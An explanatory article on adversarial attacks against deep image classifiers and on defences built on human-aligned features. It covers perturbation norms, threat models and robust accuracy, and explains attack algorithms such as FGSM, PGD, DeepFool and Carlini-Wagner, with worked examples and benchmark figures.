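# Adversarial attacks on deep image classifiers and defences based on human-aligned features

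## What are adversarial examples and human-aligned features?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The models discussed here are deep image classifiers, which are neural networks with many layers that sort images into fixed categories. The alterations to images are usually faint. A person still sees a school bus, often without noticing any change, while the model classifies the image as an ostrich. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes altering inputs in this way as an "evasion attack", in which the attacker changes the input but not the trained model.

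Adversarial alterations rarely fool people, so making a network process images more as people do might defend against them. "Human-aligned features" is an umbrella term for image features, gradients or internal representations that match what people see, use or judge similar. A network can have one of these properties without the others.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which a computer typically stores as one of 256 levels. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so that one step is 1/255. Much of the research uses two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The version of ImageNet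 described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Networks commonly take ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

The classifier itself is a function. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends. It takes the list of pixel values $x$ and returns one score $z_k$ for each class $k$. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores (the "logits") into probabilities:

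$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability, so an attacker can cause an error by raising a wrong class's score above the correct class's score. In this example, raising the second score by 1.1 would be enough.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given image, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. The same calculus can be applied to the image while the weights stay fixed, which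 gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x L$. The gradient has one entry for each colour value in the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker can use these entries to decide which way to change each pixel. Because the gradient has the same dimensions as the image, researchers can also display it as a picture and see whether it looks like anything.

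### Measuring the size of a change

A norm measures the size of an alteration by reducing the list of pixel changes to one number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three widely used norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that changed.

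The three measures can rank the same changes very differently. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 photograph by one step gives an ℓ∞ size of only about 0.004 but an ℓ0 size of 50,176 pixels, the maximum. Turning a single black pixel white gives an ℓ∞ size of 1, the maximum, but an ℓ0 size of only one pixel. The ℓ2 sizes of these two changes are close, about 1.5 and 1.7. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such metric matches human perception perfectly. For instance, sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change by all three measures, but hardly anyone would notice it.

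### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning; Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. At the end of 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep image classifiers were vulnerable too, and coined the term "adversarial examples". A group under Biggio independently found a similar method that year. For a given photograph, Szegedy's team searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give a label of the team's choosing. They succeeded on every sample they tried. In the examples they printed for AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, it labelled every altered image "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in pixel brightness.

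Random noise is far less effective than crafted changes. On handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% right after the team added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable. Crafted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The weak spots were also not specific to one training run. Digits altered to fool one small network also fooled a second network of a different width 20.3% of the time, and digits altered to fool the second fooled the first 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither network.

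Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe adversarial examples geometrically in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, each with one label. The border of a photograph's region is usually far from the photograph in a random direction, but very close in a few special directions.

### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation based on a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w \cdot x$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the image changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the score changes most when every value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every contribution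 shifts the score in the same direction. With $n$ values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the total shift is $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$.

Put in numbers for an ImageNet-sized picture. There are 150,528 values, every weight has size 0.01, and each value may move by one step, 1/255. If the attacker picks every sign, the score moves by

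$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of $n$, reaching $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 / 255 \approx 0.015$. The crafted change shifts the score about 388 times as much as the random one, although both alter every pixel by the same invisible amount. Suppose the score is the log-odds between two classes, and the classifier is 95% sure of the right answer. The crafted change lowers that confidence to about 5%, while the random one typically moves it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

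Real linear classifiers behave this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. With a budget of 0.25, the error rose to 99%. That budget is large, but people can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are nearly black-and-white. They also tried to make a small neural network more robust by adding random noise of the same size to its training images. It still misclassified 86.2% of the crafted images, compared with 89.4% without the noise. This is about what one would expect, since the effects of random positive and negative changes tend to cancel.

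Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it because designers favour components that behave linearly and are therefore easy to train. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the kind of features that networks learn, or to the geometry of their decision regions. The linear example shows that adversarial examples can arise without any unusual defect, but it does not establish their main cause in deep networks.

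### Threat models and robust accuracy

Whether an attack counts as successful depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or too easy to disprove, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole image.

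The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack, which is harder). The attacker's capabilities are usually expressed as a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed under a chosen norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, sets the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8 or 4 respectively. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has only its outputs or a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

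A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage that it labels correctly under every change the budget permits. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, meaning intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255.

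Limits on how much an attacker can change an image's pixels are a crude model of real attacks, since a real attacker might put a sticker on a road sign instead. Carlini and colleagues defend these limits by arguing that a system that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a system would withstand realistic attacks.

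### What "human-aligned" can mean

The standard perturbation budgets assume that any image within ε of a picture of a frog still looks like a frog to people. Networks that beat people on clean images can fall to the level of guessing under perturbations that would not fool a person. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that networks and people reach their decisions differently, though they add in a footnote that some adversarial examples seem to work on people who have very little time to look. The hope is that making networks decide more as people do would also remove the vulnerability.

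All defences based on human-aligned features face the difficulty that researchers generally measure human likeness as an average over a sample of images, while robustness depends on the worst image an attacker can produce. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who can search for it doesn't have to rely on chance.

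In the most intuitive sense, a network's features are human-aligned if it relies on the parts of the picture that people rely on, such as the animal rather than the grass behind it, or the outline of the ears rather than the grain of the fur. One test uses an image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and a network that tends to label such images "cat" is said to have a shape bias. An outline runs across many pixels and usually involves strong contrast, so changing each pixel value by a few steps cannot redraw it. But a network can attend to the cat and still classify the image from a faint pattern in the cat's pixels. Even a shape detector sums many small contributions, and small changes to these may add up to a large change in its output, as they do in the linear score.

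Alignment can also refer to gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe adjusting the pixels of a photograph to maximise the score of another class. With an ordinary network, the result is a grainy version of the original. With a network made robust to attack, the image comes to resemble the target class. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. It appeals to defenders because, if the steepest way to raise the "dog" score is to draw a dog, a successful attack should need a change big enough for people to see. Earlier work had treated such gradients as a by-product of robust training, and Ganz, Kawar and Elad asked in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022) whether the inference also holds in the other direction. It may not, because a gradient describes the slope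 at a single point. It doesn't give the distance to the decision boundary, and the slope may be quite different a short distance away. The relation may also vary with the degree of robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which have different effects on how readable the gradients are.

A third line of work compares similarities. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of activations, and the distances between those lists show which images the network treats as alike. People can rate the similarity of the same pairs, or pick the odd one out of three images. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) defines representational alignment as the degree of match between two systems' internal representations of the same stimuli. An adversarial example is a gross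 failure of that match, as Goodfellow and colleagues remarked, because the network puts two pictures that people cannot tell apart in different classes. A network whose distances followed human ones for every possible image would have no such pairs. But human ratings cover a limited set of images, and a network can agree with all of them while its representation still changes abruptly between the rated images. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) makes the more general point that systems with different representations can give matching outputs, and systems with similar representations can give different outputs, so alignment of representations is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment of outputs.

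Making a classifier robust does not automatically make it agree with people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 17 top-ranked robust ImageNet classifiers matched human binary judgements on 60.7% to 73.2% of cases across 1,008 test stimuli. Because people do not always agree with one another, the estimated ceiling was 86% to 88%.

Finally, researchers can compare a network with the brain directly by recording neural activity while a person or an animal views a set of images, running the network on the same images, and testing how well its activations predict the recordings. The best-known such measure is Brain-Score, which *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) cites as a product of the effort to evaluate models of human vision. The argument for this approach is that the visual system is the only working example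 of recognition that resists these perturbations, so a network that computes what the brain computes should resist them too. However, recordings are noisy and cover few sites, so a network can predict them well and still have internal directions that the recordings did not test and that an attacker may exploit. A network can also become more robust through methods that are not plausible accounts of how any animal learns to see, such as adversarial training, which trains it on new attacks against its current weights.

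## How does an attacker who can see the model build a perturbation?

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient of any score or loss with respect to the image. Each gradient takes a forward pass, which turns the image into scores, and a backward pass, which computes how much each colour value affects them. White-box attacks differ mainly in the problem they use these gradients to solve and in how many gradients they need per image, which ranges from one to hundreds of thousands.

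### Two ways to state the problem

The attacker can fix a budget ε and look for the most damaging change within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss, usually cross-entropy. The last condition keeps every colour value in the valid range. Alternatively, the attacker can look for the smallest change that flips the label:

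$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta) \ne y,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into these two families, fixed-budget and minimum-norm. The two are connected by $d(x)$, the size of the smallest perturbation that flips image $x$, because an attacker with budget ε can succeed on $x$ exactly when $d(x) \le \varepsilon$. The robust accuracy at budget ε is therefore the share of images whose distance exceeds ε, and a single list of distances gives the robust accuracy at every budget, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) sets out. For example, if three images have distances of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can flip two of them, which leaves a robust accuracy of one third. A fixed-budget attack can also serve as a minimum-norm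 attack if the attacker reruns it with different budgets and keeps the smallest that succeeds.

The loss of a deep network has many local peaks, so attacks only approximate the solution to either problem, and the distances they find are upper bounds on $d(x)$. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that good approximate solutions are still easy to find. They take this as evidence that decision boundaries are fairly smooth close to ordinary images.

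In the fixed-budget problem, the attacker raises the loss in order to change the label, but a higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label. Suppose a network with eight classes gives the correct class a probability of 30% and each of the other seven 10%. The loss is about 1.20, and the label is still right. If the correct class has 45% and one wrong class has 55%, the loss is only about 0.80, but the label is wrong. An attack that follows the loss can therefore use up its budget spreading probability over many wrong classes without making any of them more probable than the correct one.

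### A worked example

Take an "image" with three values and a linear score

$$s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 + b,$$

where a positive score means class A and a negative score class B. The current score is 0.35, and all three values are far enough from 0 and 1 that the valid range doesn't matter. The attacker has to lower the score by 0.35.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, every value may move by the same amount ε, so the attacker should move all of them, each against the sign of its weight. The score falls by $\varepsilon(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5\varepsilon$, and $0.35/3.5 = 0.1$. Under the ℓ2 norm, a large change to one value costs disproportionately more than small changes to several, and the cheapest route is to change each value in proportion to its weight. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give the formula in *DeepFool*:

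$$\delta = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w = -\frac{0.35}{5.25}\,(2,\,-1,\,0.5) \approx (-0.133,\; 0.067,\; -0.033)$$

The perturbation's length is $0.35/\sqrt{5.25} \approx 0.153$. An attacker who wants to change as few values as possible would lower only $x_1$, which has the largest weight, by 0.175.

| Measure to minimise | Perturbation | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 0.100 | 0.173 | 3 |
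| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | (−0.133, +0.067, −0.033) | 0.133 | 0.153 | 3 |
| Number of values changed (ℓ0) | (−0.175, 0, 0) | 0.175 | 0.175 | 1 |

Each perturbation brings the score to exactly zero, and making it slightly larger turns the score negative. In a deep network, the entries of the gradient play the role of the weights, and they change as the image changes. Most of the effort in designing white-box attacks goes into handling this change.

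### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues ignored the complication. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as linear across the whole budget and takes one full-sized step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

In the three-value example the signs are (−, +, −), so a budget of 0.1 reproduces the ℓ∞ perturbation in the table. The method is exact for a linear two-class model. It computes only one gradient, fewer than any other attack here, which made it attractive for generating large numbers of adversarial examples during training. In 2014 it raised a convolutional network's error on CIFAR-10 to 87.15%, with a budget of 0.1 on rescaled pixel values.

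FGSM fails when the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss further out. If the loss peaks halfway across the budget and then falls, the full step overshoots the peak. The weakness is clearest when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner tested a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the chosen class, and let it try many step sizes. With randomly chosen targets, it succeeded on 51% of CIFAR-10 images and only 2% of ImageNet images. An iterative version, which took many small steps and recalculated the gradient after each, reached 100% and 99%, so nearly all the targets were reachable, but often not along FGSM's straight line.

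A network can learn to resist FGSM without becoming robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large budgets overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and had no robustness to an iterative attack.

### Projected gradient descent

The iterative attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which is still the usual starting point for fixed-budget attacks. Its update rule is

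$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any image that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. One run goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
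4. Clip every value to within ε of its original, and to the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

If a value starts at 100 on the 255-step scale and the budget is 8, it has to stay between 92 and 108. A step of 2 up from 107 would take it to 109, so the projection moves it back to 108. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that. The attacker can repeat the procedure from other random points and count the attack as successful if any run flips the label, which guards against a single unlucky start.

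In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network using PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, then tested it with up to 20 steps. Their results show how much the choice of attack affects measured robustness. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. On handwritten digits, another of their networks kept 93.2% accuracy against one 40-step run and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps, which required 2,000 gradients per image instead of 40.

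Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The loss peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but nearly equal in height. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients of the loss. The experiment is decent evidence that restarting PGD rarely helps much, at least on those images. It is weaker evidence about other algorithms or losses, and it covered only the ℓ∞ norm. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, later comparisons found plain PGD far behind the best methods.

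When PGD fails in practice, it is usually because it takes too few steps or because its fixed step size is too large to settle on a peak or too small to reach one. Auto-PGD (APGD) addresses this by checking progress at intervals and, when the loss has stalled, halving the step size and returning to the best point so far. It is part of AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy. PGD's projection can also take a lot of computation under some norms, though for ℓ∞ it is only clipping. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compares PGD and FGSM with Frank-Wolfe methods, which need no projection because each step moves part of the way towards an extreme point of the permitted region and so stays inside it.

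### DeepFool

DeepFool approaches the minimum-norm problem by applying the linear formula over and over. At the current image, the algorithm replaces each class score with its tangent, a linear approximation, and works out how far away the boundary with each rival class would be if the scores really were linear:

$$\text{distance to class } k \approx \frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y\|_2}$$

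It then moves the image to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recalculates the gradients, and repeats until the label changes. An ℓ∞ version replaces the ℓ2 norm in the denominator with the sum of absolute values, as in the three-value example.

With a single pixel, the method is Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero. Suppose the score is $x^2 - 0.25$, which puts the true boundary at 0.5, and $x$ starts at 1. The first tangent puts the boundary at 0.625, the second at 0.5125 and the third at about 0.5002. Each estimate is closer, but the score is still slightly positive, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the final perturbation by 2%. Here this moves $x$ to about 0.490, across the boundary.

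On real networks, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three iterations. Each iteration computes a gradient for every class it considers, so implementations for ImageNet usually consider only the few highest-scoring classes. On one CIFAR-10 network in 2015, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds to find perturbations of about the same size. On an ImageNet network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. That comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM doesn't try to minimise ℓ2 length and was run with one step size for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. Under the ℓ∞ norm, FGSM's perturbations on CIFAR-10 were two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

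DeepFool is useful for quickly estimating the distance to the decision boundary. However, it is greedy and stops at the first crossing it reaches, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note is not guaranteed to be the nearest. Carlini and Wagner soon showed that it often isn't. On their CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's ℓ2 perturbations averaged 0.85, while their own attack averaged 0.17.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

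Carlini and Wagner also wanted the smallest perturbation, but they searched for it patiently. Their attack turns the requirement that the label change into a penalty, and minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The function $f$ is a margin, the lead of the best other class over the target. With $\kappa = 0$ it reaches zero when the target draws level, after which only the size of the perturbation matters. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which gives more confident mistakes.

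The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to getting a wrong label relative to keeping the perturbation small. In the three-value example, the margin is the score $s$. As long as $s$ is positive, the best perturbation for a given $c$ is $-\tfrac{c}{2}w$. At $c = 0.05$ the score is still about 0.22, so the attack fails. At $c \approx 0.133$ the score reaches zero, and the perturbation equals the ℓ2 one in the table. In a real network the attacker doesn't know the right $c$ beforehand, so the attack uses bisection to find the smallest one that works.

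The attack uses the margin instead of cross-entropy because the slope of cross-entropy changes too much as the image approaches the decision boundary. With two classes and the correct one ahead by a margin of 14, the correct class has a probability of about 0.999999. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin equals one minus this probability, or less than a millionth. At the boundary, where both probabilities are 50%, the slope is 0.5. A value of $c$ large enough to start changing the image is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary, where the loss outweighs the term that keeps the perturbation small. The margin avoids this problem because its slope is 1 throughout. Carlini and Wagner measured nearly the same imbalance in their networks, with an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example.

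"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven attack objectives on handwritten digits. With randomly chosen target classes, cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average ℓ2 change of 4.35, while the margin between logits needed 3.47. Three objectives that used the softmax probabilities directly failed in about half of attempts.

PGD is less affected by this problem because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But with limited numerical precision, a tiny gradient can lose its accuracy or round to zero, which makes its sign useless too. One early defence caused this by making the logits about 100 times larger. It stopped the attacks of the time, but the margin attack then fooled the defended networks on every image. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still treats rounding errors under cross-entropy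 as a reason why attacks overestimate robustness. Margins can mislead attacks as well. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes "imbalanced gradients", where one term of the loss has a gradient so much larger than the others that it steers the attack in a poor direction.

The attack also writes each colour value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and optimises $w_i$, which keeps the result within the valid range. Rounding the finished image to whole colour steps can undo very small perturbations, so the attack repairs any damage the rounding does. Ordinary gradient descent gets stuck on the ℓ∞ norm because the norm penalises only the largest change, so the descent reduces one value while another grows to take its place. Carlini and Wagner's separate version for this norm penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold. In 2016 this version could make an ImageNet network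 produce any label they chose by altering only the lowest bit of each colour value.

The attack takes a lot of computation. The comparison of objectives used 20 values of $c$ and 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 gradients for a single image and target. Most of those steps were a precaution, as 1,000 usually came within 5% of the final result. The attack is a good choice for measuring distances accurately on a modest number of images, but a poor one for training. If the search is cut short, it can return perturbations that are much too large, or none.

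### Attacks that change few pixels

A sparse attack minimises the number of altered pixels without limiting how much each one changes. Gradient descent can't minimise this number directly, because it stays constant as a pixel's value changes, except for a jump when the value returns to its original setting. An early method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), selects pixels greedily. At each step it scores every pair of pixels by how much changing both would raise the model's output for the target class and lower its outputs for the rest, then alters the best pair. On a 299-by-299 colour image, that means about $2^{36}$ combinations per step, far too many to evaluate.

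Carlini and Wagner worked in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel and ruling them out one at a time. They ran their ℓ2 attack on the whole image and multiplied each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much it had contributed. They then froze the least useful pixel at its original value and ran the attack again, repeating this until the attack failed. In 2016 this method needed an average of 13 changed pixels to reach a randomly chosen target on CIFAR-10, compared with 58 for JSMA. On ImageNet it could cause a misclassification by changing about 48 of the 89,401 pixels. The altered pixels were often easy to see in their images of digits, so these attacks are better evidence of how few pixels can decide a label than of how invisible a change can be. Each round starts from the perturbation found in the previous one, so the whole search takes about as long as the ℓ2 attack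 from a single starting point on digits and CIFAR-10, but much longer on ImageNet.

Newer sparse attacks reformulate the problem so that they can use gradient descent. σ-zero, the strongest in the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the count of altered values with a smooth approximation whose gradient is usable. It needed about 1,000 gradients per image. A faster method, VFGA, averaged 18 gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and 44 on ImageNet, but succeeded on only 63.6% of ImageNet images.

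### One perturbation for many images

Every attack so far starts again for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single pattern $v$, added to most natural photographs, can change a network's label for them. The attacker looks for a pattern that satisfies two conditions,

$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad P_x\big(\text{label of } x+v \ne \text{label of } x\big) \ge q,$$

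where $q$ is the share of images to fool. The original method works through a collection of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool one, DeepFool calculates the small extra change that would, and the algorithm adds this to the pattern and projects the total back into the budget.

The three-value example shows why universal perturbations can exist. The perturbation (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) lowers the score of every input by 0.35, so it flips all class A inputs with scores below 0.35. It also pushes every class B input further from the boundary, so even for a linear classifier, a universal perturbation works on only one class. Deep networks have no single weight vector, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the directions of greatest curvature in the loss are similar across images. Universal perturbations lie mostly in these shared directions.

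An attacker needs many gradients to compute a universal perturbation, but can then apply it without computing any more. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) notes that the attacker can calculate the pattern beforehand and add it on the fly to new images. The same pattern often fools other networks too. However, it fails on some images and has to be larger than a perturbation made for a single image. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) puts the distortion at about 4%, which people can often just notice. DeepFool's perturbations for individual ImageNet photographs were about 15 to 20 times smaller.

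### Which methods are still in use

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack found, then scored every attack by how close it came to these minimums. A score of 100% means that the attack matched them all. The table gives some of their results for five CIFAR-10 networks. The results for FGSM, DeepFool, PGD and Carlini-Wagner come from the list of worst performers, which shows the weakest of several similar implementations.

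| Attack | Norm | Gradients per image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 20 | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | ℓ∞ | 128 | 46.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ∞ | 640 | 62.5% |
| Auto-PGD | ℓ∞ | 755 | 97.5% |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | 255 | 40.6% |
| DDN | ℓ2 | 998 | 92.9% |
| PGD | ℓ1 | 990 | 55.6% |
| PDPGD | ℓ1 | 995 | 93.2% |
| σ-zero | ℓ0 | 999 | 98.4% |

FGSM uses 20 gradients here because the test reran it at different budgets. The Carlini-Wagner score is somewhat unfair because the limit allowed only a small fraction of the attack's original search. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) avoids that search by enlarging the permitted distance while the label is correct and shrinking it once the label flips. PDPGD, a primal-dual method, adjusts the weight of the penalty during a single run. Nearly all the top attacks discard the gradient's magnitude, and none of the winners used a fixed step size.

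Implementation mattered almost as much as the choice of algorithm. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, one implementation of Auto-PGD scored 97% and another scored 39.1%. The higher-scoring one used a margin-based loss by default and the lower-scoring one used cross-entropy, though Cinà and colleagues did not isolate this as the cause.

The older attacks are now used mostly to train and test defences. FGSM and PGD are still the standard attacks in work on adversarial training, such as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026). PGD and AutoAttack are still common tests of new training methods, and *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses both. To measure distances, Scionis and colleagues (2026) assembled seven minimum-norm solvers, including DDN, PDPGD, σ-zero and a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its budget as it runs. They left out FGSM,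 DeepFool and the original Carlini-Wagner attack.

An algorithm then divided a fixed number of passes among the solvers. Of 12,000 passes per image under the ℓ∞ norm, it gave 4,300 to Auto-PGD with a margin-based loss, 3,200 to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 3,500 to PDPGD and 1,000 to another minimum-norm solver, FMN. The margin-based loss is thus still in use, although newer attacks have replaced the one that made it popular. It has not replaced cross-entropy, because each loss finds perturbations that the other misses.

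## How do attacks work without access to the model, or without a small perturbation?

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can't calculate its gradients. The attacker can instead compute a perturbation on a different model and hope that it also fools the target. Or they can send the target many slightly different images and use its outputs, which may include a score for every class or only the top label, to work out what to change. Both methods are usually used to find the same kind of small perturbation as white-box attacks. Other attackers drop the limit on pixel changes and rotate the image, repaint the object or put a sticker on it.

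### Transfer from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a network for a similar task, called a substitute or surrogate. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting image to the target, without having to query the target beforehand. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) point out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that training a good substitute usually requires data similar to the target's training data. An attacker without such data can generate images and have the target label them, but by 2017 researchers had shown this to work only on simple datasets such as handwritten digits.

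In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of transfer, networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights partly lines up with another's. The attack can work even when the match is poor. In the earlier ImageNet-sized example, a perturbation built from a substitute whose weights agree in sign with the target's in only 55% of places would still move the target's score by 10% of the maximum, about 39 times as much as random signs typically do.

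For deep networks, the evidence comes from comparing internal representations. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and two larger vision-language models. They then compared which photographs each network represented as similar. These patterns of similarity matched closely across several late layers, and the match was not always closest at the final layers. Their attack therefore uses a range of late layers. It transferred much better than two attacks that used only the final layer of the same substitutes, but it also differs from them in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layers.

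Attackers can also compute one perturbation against several substitutes at once, which favours directions the networks share. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% for this method in some settings. They also note as a weakness that defences trained on perturbations from a fixed set of other networks blocked nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition.

### Attacks that use the returned scores

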